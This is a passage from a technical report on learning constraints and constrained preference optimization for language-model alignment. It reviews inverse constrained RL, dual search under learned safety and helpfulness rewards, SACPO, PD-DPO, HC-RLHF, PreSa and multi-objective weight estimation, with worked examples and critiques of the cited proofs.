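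For example, suppose a driver chooses randomly between a fast and a slow road, with log-odds equal to the difference in value. The fast road is worth 1 more to this driver, who would take it on 73% of trips, but a limit allows only 30%. A second driver has no limit but values the fast road 0.85 less than the slow one, and so also takes it on 30% of trips. No number of observed trips can distinguish the two drivers. If the fast road later becomes worth 1 more to both, the driver with the limit stays at 30%, while the other rises to 54%.

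Many ICRL algorithms repeat two steps. They train a policy to maximize the known reward under the current constraint, then tighten the constraint wherever this policy goes and the expert does not. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the second step as training a classifier to distinguish the states the learned policy visits from those the expert visits. The policy's high-reward behaviour thus supplies the negative examples that demonstrations lack. Fitting one constraint to several tasks at once also helps, because different rewards lead the policy into different forbidden regions.

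### Many constraints fit a known reward

Even when the reward is known, demonstrations can leave much of the constraint undetermined. If the expert cares only about speed and picks B, any minimum comfort level above 2 and up to 6 is consistent with the choice. Controller C is slower than B, so the expert would have avoided it whether or not it was permitted. If an engineer adds a controller D with speed 8 and comfort 4, the demonstrations provide no evidence about whether D is allowed.

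Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the whole set of cost functions that fit the expert, instead of a single one. They consider a finite number of states and actions and compare the long-run cost of each action with that of the expert's behaviour from the same state:

- An action that the expert takes must have the same long-run cost as the expert's behaviour.
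- An action that the expert avoids although it would earn more reward must have a higher cost.
- An action that the expert avoids and that would earn no more reward must not have a higher cost.

The last condition is a convention. Such an action may well be forbidden in reality, but the method searches for the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behaviour, and explaining it doesn't require forbidding the action. The size of the extra cost in the second condition is also undetermined.

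The conditions require either a hard constraint, which allows no cost, or a deterministic expert. An expert who randomizes can stay within an average limit by mixing high-cost and low-cost actions, which makes it unclear which action has which cost.

Unlike an inner approximation, a search for the smallest constraint leaves everything in the feasible set that the data do not rule out, so the learned set can be too permissive. In two of the four grid worlds that Yue, Li and Liu tested, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one, because some forbidden squares had no effect on the best route. Missing those squares does no harm while the task stays the same, but if the goal moves, the best route under the learned constraint may cross them.

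### How many samples constraint inference needs

Yue, Li and Liu analyze an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. Each sample shows where an action leads, and the algorithm can see the expert's choice in every state it visits. The estimate counts as accurate if every cost function that truly fits the expert has a close match in the estimated set, and every function in the estimated set has a close match among those that truly fit. A match is close if the long-run costs under optimal policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Requiring matches in both directions rules out estimated sets that are too small or too large.

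Their basic algorithm, BEAR, explores where the bound on the remaining error is largest. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and discount factor $\gamma$, it achieves this accuracy with probability at least $1-\delta$ after at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The factor $\sigma$ also hides a lot. It grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and as the inverse of the smallest nonzero difference in long-run reward between an action and the expert's behaviour. If an alternative is only slightly better or worse than what the expert does, it takes many samples to tell whether the expert gave up any reward by avoiding it.

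Together, these factors make the bound grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^6$. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest difference of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about $5\times10^{13}$ samples. This is an upper bound, and Yue, Li and Liu leave lower bounds to future work, so the number of samples actually needed may be far smaller.

A second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal. Its bound is never worse than BEAR's, and it improves when the cost limit is tight or when forbidden actions have much higher costs than permitted ones. In the grid-world experiments, PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six exploration methods tested.

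The theorem assumes that the algorithm may explore freely, which can be unsafe. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that even methods that learn from a fixed dataset usually need examples from policies that may have broken the constraint. Their method, CF-KKT, uses only safe demonstrations and a known reward.

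One method uses the conditions that hold at a constrained optimum. If a driver could gain reward by going slightly faster than 100 km/h but stays at exactly 100, some limit must apply there. The demonstration then locates the boundary, rather than just a permitted point. If the driver would choose 100 even without a limit, the demonstration does not show where the boundary is.

The other approach is to create negative examples by simulation, so nobody has to perform the forbidden behaviour. CF-KKT learns from the demonstrations how actions change the situation nearby, uses this model to generate slightly different behaviour that would earn more reward, and treats that behaviour as forbidden. This requires the expert to be at least locally optimal, because otherwise the expert may simply have overlooked the better behaviour.

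In simulated control tasks, CF-KKT recovered constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour than existing methods for fixed datasets. Its theory covers how errors in the learned dynamics affect the estimated constraint when the form of the constraint is known. Zhang and colleagues note that ICRL methods in general have few guarantees on how accurately they recover the constraint.

If some of the available demonstrations are bad, people can also rank the demonstrations. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask people to sort them into groups such as good, bad and very bad, then fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a margin between groups. The margins let the method learn that one violation is much worse than another, and the method doesn't have to train a new policy at every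 step. It still assumes that the ordinary reward is known. It also represents each constraint as a penalty for every violation, so it learns preference weights, which may need to change when the task does.

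## Optimizing when the objective and the constraint are both learned

Most of the methods in the last two sections learn a constraint but take the objective as known. In language-model alignment, people's judgements usually have to supply both. Annotators compare pairs of responses twice, for example once for helpfulness and once for safety. Developers fit a reward $r_1$ to one set of answers and a reward $r_2$ to the other, then look for the policy that solves

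$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r_1]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r_2]\ge b .$$

The averages are taken over prompts and responses, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, and $b$ is the lower bound on the constrained quality. Either quality can serve as the objective.

### Comparisons do not fix a zero point

Comparisons cannot determine an absolute level such as the floor $b$, and Latham and Moharrami point out that the missing constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for a bread recipe and another for instructions for making a weapon, and annotators compare two responses to each. If the safer response is safer by the same amount in both cases, it wins equally often, so we cannot tell from the comparisons that both recipes are harmless and both sets of instructions are unacceptable. This difference affects $G(\pi)$ and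 therefore which policies meet the floor.

A linear model still has this problem, even though it produces absolute values by giving the zero feature vector a value of zero. Subtracting a fixed vector from the features of every response to a prompt would change those values without changing any comparison. A designer who wants an absolute floor therefore needs other information to calibrate the scale.

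A floor relative to the reference policy avoids the problem:

$$G(\pi)-G(\pi_0)\ge\Delta_{\min}.$$

Both policies are evaluated on the same prompts, so any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels. However, requiring a policy to improve on the reference policy is different from requiring it to be acceptably safe. If the reference is very unsafe, a policy can improve on it by the required amount and still be unacceptable.

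Yes-or-no labels can supply the missing zero. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, give every response a cost and assume that the log-odds of a person labelling it "high-cost" equal that cost. People therefore apply the label to a zero-cost response half of the time. This approach requires a given cost difference to have the same effect on labels as on comparisons.

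Chittepu and colleagues, by contrast, fit their cost model to comparisons alone and then require the average cost to stay below an absolute threshold, such as 0 or −4. The comparisons don't establish which average cost people would find acceptable. The method builds on Safe RLHF but omits two terms from its training loss. Those terms raise the costs of responses labelled harmful and lower the costs of harmless ones, so that zero marks the boundary between them.

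### Searching for the price of the constraint

Latham and Moharrami start with a fixed batch of comparisons and a calibrated floor. They fit $r_1$ and $r_2$ separately by maximum likelihood, limiting the length of each weight vector to $B$. The MLE bound from earlier in the report then guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated value of $r_1$ is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the truth and every estimated value of $r_2$ is within $\varepsilon_2$. The two labels on the same pair may depend on each other in any way, so one annotator can give both.

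The next step replaces the constraint with a price $\lambda\ge0$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(G(\pi)-b\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is the usual penalized problem with the combined reward $r_1+\lambda r_2$, so the best policy has the closed form

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{(r_1(a)+\lambda r_2(a))/\eta}.$$

The algorithm only has to find the number $\lambda$, rather than search over all policies. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the largest value of $\mathcal L$ over policies for a given $\lambda$. Its derivative is $G(\pi_\lambda)-b$, and its second derivative is the average variance of $r_2$ under $\pi_\lambda$, divided by $\eta$. Since variance is never negative, raising $\lambda$ never lowers $G(\pi_\lambda)$. The algorithm starts at $\lambda=0$ and increases $\lambda$ in proportion to the shortfall $b-G(\pi_\lambda)$ until the policy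 meets the floor $b$.

For example, suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. Response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and B scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The penalty strength is $\eta=0.5$ and average safety must be at least 0.4, so the policy has to give B at least 40% of the time. With $\lambda=0$ it gives B only 12% of the time. The search moves $\lambda$ to 0.56, then 0.77, then 0.80, where the share of B reaches 40%.

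Raising the floor by a small amount lowers the best achievable $J$ by about the final $\lambda$ times that amount, so raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the best $J$ by about 0.008.

### Why errors in the constraint cost more

The search uses estimated rewards, so the policy it finds may miss the true floor or lose value. Let $\hat\pi_\lambda$ be the policy for multiplier $\lambda$ under the estimated rewards, and let $h$ be the amount by which its estimated $G$ exceeds $b$ (negative if it falls short). Latham and Moharrami prove that

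$$\text{violation}\;\le\;\max(0,\ \varepsilon_2-h),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_\lambda)\;\le\;A+\lambda\,(\varepsilon_2+h),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best permitted policy and $A=\min\{2\varepsilon_1,\ \varepsilon_1^2/(2\eta)\}$ is the loss bound for the problem without a constraint.

The bound on violation holds because the true $G$ is at most $\varepsilon_2$ below the estimate. For the bound on $J$, the argument from the unconstrained problem still applies because $\hat\pi_\lambda$ maximizes the estimated Lagrangian. It gives $A$, plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the estimated $G$ of $\hat\pi_\lambda$ exceeds that of $\pi^*$. The true $G$ of $\pi^*$ is at least $b$, so its estimated $G$ is at least $b-\varepsilon_2$, and the excess is at most $\varepsilon_2+h$.

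A designer can choose $h$ by searching with a floor slightly different from the true one. If the search meets its floor exactly, the inequalities give these guarantees:

| Floor used in the search | Violation at most | Loss in $J$ at most |
|---|---|---|
| $b-\varepsilon_2$ | $2\varepsilon_2$ | $A$ |
| $b$ | $\varepsilon_2$ | $A+\lambda\varepsilon_2$ |
| $b+\varepsilon_2$ | 0 | $A+2\lambda\varepsilon_2$ |

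Errors in the objective have a quadratic effect on the value because $J$ is nearly flat around its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy loses very little. When a constraint binds, $J$ still has slope $\lambda$ at the constrained optimum, so an error that moves the boundary by $\varepsilon_2$ changes the value by about $\lambda\varepsilon_2$.

In the example, an error of 0.05 in helpfulness causes a loss of at most $0.05^2/(2\cdot0.5)=0.0025$. If the safety estimates of both responses are 0.05 too low and the designer also raises the floor by 0.05, the policy has to give B 50% of the time instead of 40%, and $J$ falls from 0.59 to 0.50. Shifting both helpfulness estimates equally would have no effect, because it leaves the policy unchanged.

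### Tightening the floor

The last row of the table is Latham and Moharrami's conservative method. It has three steps:

1. Raise the floor to $b+\varepsilon_2$. If the policy for $\lambda=0$ already meets it, return that policy.
2. Otherwise, take the policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated $r_2$. If even this policy does not clear the raised floor, stop and return nothing.
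3. Use this policy to calculate an upper limit $\bar\lambda$ on the multiplier, then bisect between 0 and $\bar\lambda$. Always keep an upper end whose policy meets the raised floor, and return that policy after $T$ steps.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy meets the true floor. Up to constants, its loss in $J$ is at most

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta\,\gamma^2\mu\,n}\;+\;\frac{\bar\lambda}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\mu\,n}}\;+\;L\,\bar\lambda^2\,2^{-T}.$$

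Here $\gamma$ is the curvature constant from the MLE bound, $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected covariance of feature differences, and $L$ bounds how fast $G$ changes with $\lambda$. Twenty bisection steps make the last term about a million times smaller. Of the other two terms, four times as many comparisons divide the objective's by four but only halve the constraint's, so the constraint's term eventually dominates. Learning the constraint therefore slows the rate to $1/\sqrt n$, from the $1/n$ that the KL penalty gives when only the objective is learned.

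The bisection requires determining whether each policy lies above or below the floor. Latham and Moharrami therefore assume that the algorithm can calculate expectations exactly, over a known set of prompts and every possible response. This is realistic if the policy chooses from a short list of candidate responses, but not if a language model generates free text, in which case the method would need a separate margin for sampling error.

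Most of the analysis extends to several constraints. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and the errors add up, weighted by those multipliers. The bisection doesn't extend, because there is no longer a single number to search over.

### Slater's condition

All these bounds need a finite multiplier. Slater's condition ensures this by requiring some policy $\tilde\pi$ that clears the floor by a positive margin $\rho$. It implies that the optimal multiplier satisfies

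$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{g(0)-J(\tilde\pi)}{\rho},$$

because $g(0)\ge g(\lambda^*)\ge\mathcal L(\tilde\pi,\lambda^*)\ge J(\tilde\pi)+\lambda^*\rho$.

If the floor in the example were 1, the only permitted policy would be to always give B. Every finite $\lambda$ leaves some probability on A, so the search would keep increasing $\lambda$ forever without reaching the floor. Raising the floor by any amount would leave no permitted policy, and the bound $A+2\lambda\varepsilon_2$ would be infinite.

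The multiplier stays finite close to this limit, but it rises from 0.8 at a floor of 0.4 to 3.3 at 0.99 and 4.5 at 0.999. The general bound on $\lambda^*$ grows much faster. When $\tilde\pi$ always gives B, the bound rises from 1.8 at a floor of 0.4 to 106 at 0.99. An algorithm that relies on this bound can therefore have a very weak guarantee even when the true multiplier is moderate.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that Slater's condition is easy to meet for safety, since a model can refuse every request that might lead to a harmful answer. Refusing does not help if the constraint is a minimum level of helpfulness. Latham and Moharrami instead use data to check the condition. If the estimated $G$ of some policy exceeds $b$ by more than its estimation error, the condition holds with high probability. The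 conservative method can always find a suitable policy if the true margin exceeds $2\varepsilon_2$.

### The sample cost of allowing no violation

In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent makes a sequence of decisions under a limit on total cost. If small violations of the limit are allowed, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes suffice for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Ruling out violations raises this to about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which a policy can satisfy the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* obtains the stricter result by tightening the limit by an amount $\Delta$, which accounts for the extra factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$.

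Suppose that the agent follows the optimal policy in most episodes and the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of them. On average this mixture meets the tightened limit. It loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward, since an episode is worth at most $H$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon/2$, the tightening can be at most

$$\Delta=\frac{\varepsilon\,\zeta}{2H}.$$

The agent then has to estimate costs to within about $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which takes on the order of

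$$\frac{SAH^3}{\Delta^2}=\frac{4\,SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes. Apart from the constant, strict feasibility multiplies the number of episodes by $(H/\zeta)^2$. The ratio $H/\zeta$ is also the bound that Slater's condition puts on the multiplier, so the extra cost is the square of the largest possible price. With 20 steps and a margin of 2, it is a factor of 100.

Both rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The rate when small violations are allowed matches the lower bound for learning without any constraint. The strict rate matches a lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for learners that can sample any state and action.

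The strict guarantee applies to the mixture of policies that the algorithm returns. Individual policies in the mixture may break the limit, and the agent may also break it while learning. The algorithm also requires the value of $\zeta$ in advance.

### A test on safety and helpfulness data

Latham and Moharrami tested their dual search on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with about 74,000 training comparisons and 7,000 test comparisons. Each comparison records which of two responses is safer and which is more helpful. They made safety the objective and required a minimum level of helpfulness. They used a fixed text encoder to turn each prompt and response into a vector of 768 numbers, then fit one linear reward to the safety labels and another to the helpfulness labels.

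The floor was 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated helpfulness to the highest estimate achievable with the available responses. On the training data, the reference policy fell short of this floor by 0.2394, and the learned policy fell short by 0.0006 after 1,000 steps. On the test data, the learned policy met the floor, with an estimated helpfulness of −0.629 against a floor of −0.647. Its estimated safety on the training data also rose, from −1.90 to −1.60.

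These results show that the search can find a policy that meets a constraint under the learned rewards. They provide little evidence about whether the policy meets the true constraint, because the same learned reward defined the floor, guided the search and measured the result. The researchers did not check whether people found the chosen responses more helpful. They trained no language model, since the policy only chose between the two stored responses for each prompt. Their theorems do not cover the hand-tuned step size or the averaged multiplier they used.

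The theory gives no useful guarantee for this experiment. The longer of the two fitted weight vectors had a length of about 116. With $B=116$, the curvature constant $\gamma$ is about $10^{-101}$, so the bound requires more than $10^{200}$ comparisons, and even a refined version requires more than $10^{100}$. This leaves only the trivial guarantee that two values between −116 and 116 differ by at most 232. If the conservative method used 232 as its margin, it would raise the floor above every possible estimate and return nothing. The true errors are probably far smaller, because the reported average scores all lie between −2 and 0, so most real pairs are unlikely to have value gaps near 232.

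Simulations with known rewards are better evidence about true violation. Latham and Moharrami used 100 prompts, 10 responses per prompt and up to 3,000 comparisons. As the number of comparisons grew, both the true violation and the loss in $J$ approached zero. With few comparisons, the violation was larger when the reference policy favoured the objective over the constrained quality.

### Other ways to combine the feedback

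Four other methods use similar data but differ in what they guarantee. Wachi and colleagues' SACPO trains a language model for one quality, then the other. Wei and colleagues' PD-DPO also adjusts the multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues' HC-RLHF tests the finished model before returning it. PreSa (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, 2026) learns to control robots and vehicles from comparisons and safety labels.

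| Method | Feedback | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative dual search | Comparisons for both qualities | Floor met with probability $1-\delta$; bounded loss | Bradley–Terry, linear rewards, calibrated floor, exact expectations |
| SACPO | Comparisons or "desirable"/"undesirable" labels for each quality | Bounds on loss and violation that grow exponentially with the errors | Linear rewards, Slater's condition, a good multiplier chosen by the user |
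| PD-DPO | Comparisons for both, plus yes-or-no cost labels | Bounds on loss and violation for a mixture of policies | Bradley–Terry, Slater's condition, a known upper limit on the multiplier |
| HC-RLHF | Comparisons for both | Returned model meets the limit, by its own cost model, with probability $1-\delta$ | Normal or bounded test scores, same kinds of prompts in deployment |
| PreSa | Comparisons for reward, yes-or-no safety labels | No finite-sample bound | |

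**SACPO.** The closed form of the optimal policy makes it possible to train in two stages. Since $e^{x+y}=e^xe^y$, the constrained optimum is

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{r_1}(a)\,e^{\lambda^* r_2(a)/\eta},$$

where $\pi_{r_1}$ is the best policy for $r_1$ alone. Developers can therefore run DPO on the helpfulness data, then run it again on the safety data with the resulting model as the reference policy and $\eta/\lambda$ as the penalty strength. In the two-response example, the helpfulness stage leaves B with 12%, and the safety stage multiplies the odds of B by $e^{0.80/0.5}\approx5$, which brings it to 40%. The two datasets can contain different prompts, and in theory the order of the stages doesn't matter.

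SACPO does not find $\lambda$. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values, and also averaged the parameters of a model trained for helpfulness with those of a model trained strongly for safety. Their bounds contain the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac2\eta\big[\text{estimation error}+|\lambda^*-\lambda|\,B\big]\Big).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $B=1$, an error of 0.5 in the multiplier makes this factor at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, regardless of the amount of data. The bound on the loss is also loose even with unlimited data and the correct multiplier. SACPO then returns the optimal policy, but the stated bound is still $\lambda^*(B-b)$.

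In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, models trained for helpfulness and then trained with DPO for safety were both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF models. Safety training worked much worse with "desirable"/"undesirable" labels than with comparisons. The order of the stages sometimes mattered, contrary to the theory.

**PD-DPO.** Wei and colleagues also train a model for reward alone, $\pi_{r_1}$, and then use it to learn from the cost comparisons. If $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, the difference in cost between two responses is

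$$c(a)-c(a')=\frac\eta\lambda\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{r_1}(a)}{\pi_\lambda(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_{r_1}(a')}{\pi_\lambda(a')}\Big].$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives a training loss for $\pi_\lambda$ that needs no separate cost model. For a fixed $\lambda$, this loss is algebraically the same as the one in SACPO's safety stage, although Wei and colleagues present it as different. PD-DPO adds a way to adjust $\lambda$. It estimates the current policy's average cost from yes-or-no labels on the reference policy's responses, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. It raises $\lambda$ if the estimate is above zero, lowers it if the estimate is below zero, and trains again. The final output is a random mixture of the policies from all iterations.

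The resulting bounds require only an upper limit on the optimal multiplier, not its exact value. However, the analysis treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the bounds grow with the number of entries, which is enormous for free text. The bounds also require good coverage of every policy the algorithm passes through, and people have to label the same response repeatedly. A version that collects new comparisons as it learns removes the coverage requirement. In a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 responses, where the initial data covered the best permitted responses poorly, this version approached the optimum and the fixed-batch version did not.

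With language models, Wei and colleagues mostly kept $\lambda$ fixed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 increased the harmlessness score from 5.6 to 13.6 and lowered the reward from 3.6 to 2.6. SACPO scored −0.2 and −1.4 on the same two measures. The two methods use the same loss when $\lambda$ is fixed, so the large gap probably comes from the penalty strengths and other training choices. Separate learned models produced these scores, so this test does not measure true violation either.

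Wei and colleagues also propose a variant whose constraint limits how often people would judge a response costlier than one from the reference policy. This constraint is relative, so it needs no zero point.

Gong and colleagues designed **PreSa** for tasks with long sequences of actions, where errors in separate reward and cost models can compound. People compare short segments of behaviour for reward and label each segment safe or unsafe, but they don't have to compare costs. PreSa scores a segment by how much more likely the learned policy is to produce it than the reference policy. It then fits the reward comparisons while requiring these scores to predict the safety labels correctly with at least a chosen average probability.

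This constraint limits errors on the labelled segments but does not directly limit how often the learned policy behaves unsafely, which may depend on situations missing from the data. The evidence for safety is therefore experimental. In simulated control tasks, PreSa matched or exceeded the safety of methods that had access to the true costs. With real human feedback on driving, it completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than an adapted version of Safe RLHF.

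**HC-RLHF.** Chittepu and colleagues split their prompts into two sets. They train a candidate model on one set, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard error to stay below the limit. They then run the candidate on the other prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. The method returns the candidate only if this bound is within the limit. The tightened constraint in training makes the candidate more likely to pass this test, but the guarantee comes entirely from the test.

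Testing a finished model takes far less data than bounding the error of every weight. With $m$ test prompts, costs of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is about $1.28\,\sigma/\sqrt m$. It doesn't depend on the number of features or the curvature constant. With 4,000 prompts, the margin is about 2% of a standard deviation. The learned cost model scores the test responses, so no person has to label them.

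In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta=0.1$, every candidate passed the test and met the limit on a larger set of prompts. With no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 9.5%, just below the promised maximum of 10%. In single trials with a larger model and five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

If people judged the responses, the same test would measure the responses against people's own standards. Suppose they labelled one response to each of 4,000 fresh prompts as acceptable or unacceptable. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 90% confidence, the true share of responses they would reject is at most 1.7 percentage points above the share they rejected in the test. This bound requires only that future prompts and judges resemble those in the test, so it doesn't need a reward model, the Bradley–Terry assumption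 or a calibrated zero.

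## Learning weights for several objectives or several people

The methods of the last section gave each quality its own reward model and used a floor to settle the trade-off between them. If there is no floor, developers with $k$ reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ need weights to combine them:

$$r(a)=w_1r_1(a)+\dots+w_kr_k(a).$$

The features are now the reward models' scores, so there are few weights to estimate. Safety, helpfulness and humour need only three, while a single reward model can have thousands. But the scores are also estimates, and people may disagree about the weights. Shao and colleagues found one user's weights from that user's comparisons of policies, whereas the data here usually come from many people.

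### Overall comparisons of scored options

If the scores are exact and people say which of two options is better overall, logistic regression on the score differences estimates the weights, and the MLE bound applies with $d=k$. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, claim a stronger result for what they call multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning. They state that $d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a constant, recover the Pareto front to within $\varepsilon$, and that this is the best possible dependence on $d$ and $\varepsilon$. The Pareto front is the set of options for which no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another.

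Cherukuri and Lala's proofs apply only to the regression. It takes every option's score vector as given and returns one weight vector, so it does not learn the objectives. The Pareto front depends only on the scores, so anyone who has them can compute it without human feedback. To cover a range of preferences, Cherukuri and Lala refit the regression on subsets of the data and combine the estimates. But their model assumes that a single weight vector generated all the answers, so the estimates converge to that vector as the data grows.

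The proof of the sample size also has a gap. It shows that $d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon'^2$ comparisons reduce the error in the average loss to $\varepsilon'$, which implies a weight error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon'}$. Reaching a weight error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons, which is 100 times the stated number at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The gradient argument of Zhu and colleagues shows that the stated $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate is still correct for the weights if the comparisons cover every direction well.

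The lower bound compares two problems that have the same options and scores and differ only in their weights. Both have the same Pareto front, so the proof does not show that the front is hard to find. The paper defines a measure of regret but never bounds it. In a simulated thermostat task, the full method had an average weight error of 0.136, compared with 0.139 for plain logistic regression.

### Weights from what people report on

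Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, estimate weights from which objective people choose to report on. They consider groups that agree on how safe or how funny a response is but disagree on how much safety and humour matter. In each round, a language model gives two responses to a prompt. Each group names the objective on which it sees the greatest difference and says which response is better on that objective. If the scores of the two responses differ by $\Delta_i$ on objective $i$, the probability that a group names objective $i$ is

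$$P(i)=\frac{e^{w_i|\Delta_i|}}{\sum_j e^{w_j|\Delta_j|}},$$

where the group's weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Xiong and Singh fit the weights by maximum likelihood, with estimated rewards in place of the true ones. (The paper's formula adds up the probabilities, but maximum likelihood requires adding their logarithms.)

The weights generally differ from the reporting frequencies. Suppose two responses differ by 2 in helpfulness and by 1 in safety, and a group's weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. The exponents are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the group names helpfulness 47.5% of the time. Solving the formula for the helpfulness weight, given this 47.5%, recovers 0.3. With 400 reports, the standard error of this weight is about 0.03.

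The formula also assumes a fixed level of consistency in people's answers. With two objectives, it implies that a group that gives one of them no weight still names it 27% of the time when the other differs by 1. If the group in the example were five times as consistent as the formula assumes, it would name helpfulness 38% of the time, and the estimated weight would be 0.17 instead of 0.3. Collecting more reports would not correct this error.

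Xiong and Singh prove that the error in the weights falls as $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, and their proof accounts for errors in the estimated rewards. The proof assumes that on every objective, responses from the optimal policy differ from the reference policy's by at least some amount $g$ on average. If responses never differed in humour, for example, the reports would contain no information about its weight. The bound contains the factor $e^{8/\eta}/g$. With a KL penalty of strength $\eta=0.1$, $e^{8/\eta}$ is about $5\times10^{34}$, so the bound is too large to give a usable sample size.

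### Rules other than a weighted average

A weighted average can favour a response that is excellent on one objective and terrible on another. Xiong and Singh therefore allow the more general rule

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1 .$$

With $p=1$ this is the weighted average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit $p\to-\infty$ only the lowest score matters. For example, with equal weights, scores of (9, 1) average 5 and scores of (4, 4) average 4. At $p=\frac12$ both options have a value of 4, and for any smaller $p$ the balanced option has the higher value.

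Such rules need a meaningful zero point, which comparisons do not provide. Adding 8 to every score on the second objective changes no comparison on that objective, but turns the two options into (9, 9) and (4, 12). The rule that uses only the lowest score now prefers the first option instead of the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant is unaffected by such shifts. Xiong and Singh avoid the problem by assuming a known baseline policy whose average score is the same known number on every objective.

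For a weighted average, developers can combine the best policies for the separate objectives without further training, by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Other values of $p$ have no such formula. Xiong and Singh therefore choose a required level $c$ and look for a policy whose average scores, minus the KL penalty, come as close as possible to the target set, which contains every score vector that the rule values at $c$ or more. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

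1. Average the score vectors of all the policies found so far.
2. Find the nearest point in the target set.
3. Use the direction towards that point as temporary weights, and find the best policy for that weighted average.

The algorithm returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. If both scores must be at least 4 and the current average is (6, 2), the nearest point that meets both requirements is (6, 4), so the next policy optimizes only the second objective.

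With several groups, each group has its own target set. The algorithm can aim for the region where all the sets overlap, which Xiong and Singh call consensus, or minimize a combination of the distances to the separate sets. (A minimum welfare level for each group could instead enter as a constraint, as in the last section.)

For consensus with learned weights, the distance of the returned mixture from the target exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. For combined distances the rate is $T^{-1/(2q)}$, where $q$ sets how much weight the largest distances get, so at $q=2$ halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. These bounds are on distance, which matches value only if $c$ is well chosen. If $c$ is too low, every policy inside the target set has distance zero, even if a much better one exists, and if $c$ is too high, the closest policy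 may not be the best under the rule. When only the lowest score matters, the resulting loss is at most $(\sqrt k+1)$ times the error in $c$. With four objectives and an error of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.3.

The method therefore requires each rater's group, the objective the rater reports on, and the values of $p$ and $c$. Xiong and Singh tested the projection step on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but set the weights themselves, so the tests don't evaluate the weight estimator. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights and $p=\frac12$, their policy came within 0.015 of the target, while two methods based on weighted averages came within 0.078 and 0.103. For harmlessness and humour, one of those two methods did about as well as theirs at three of the five weight settings. With two groups, a simpler method that maximizes the lowest of several rewards came closer to the target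 than theirs in three of ten settings.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

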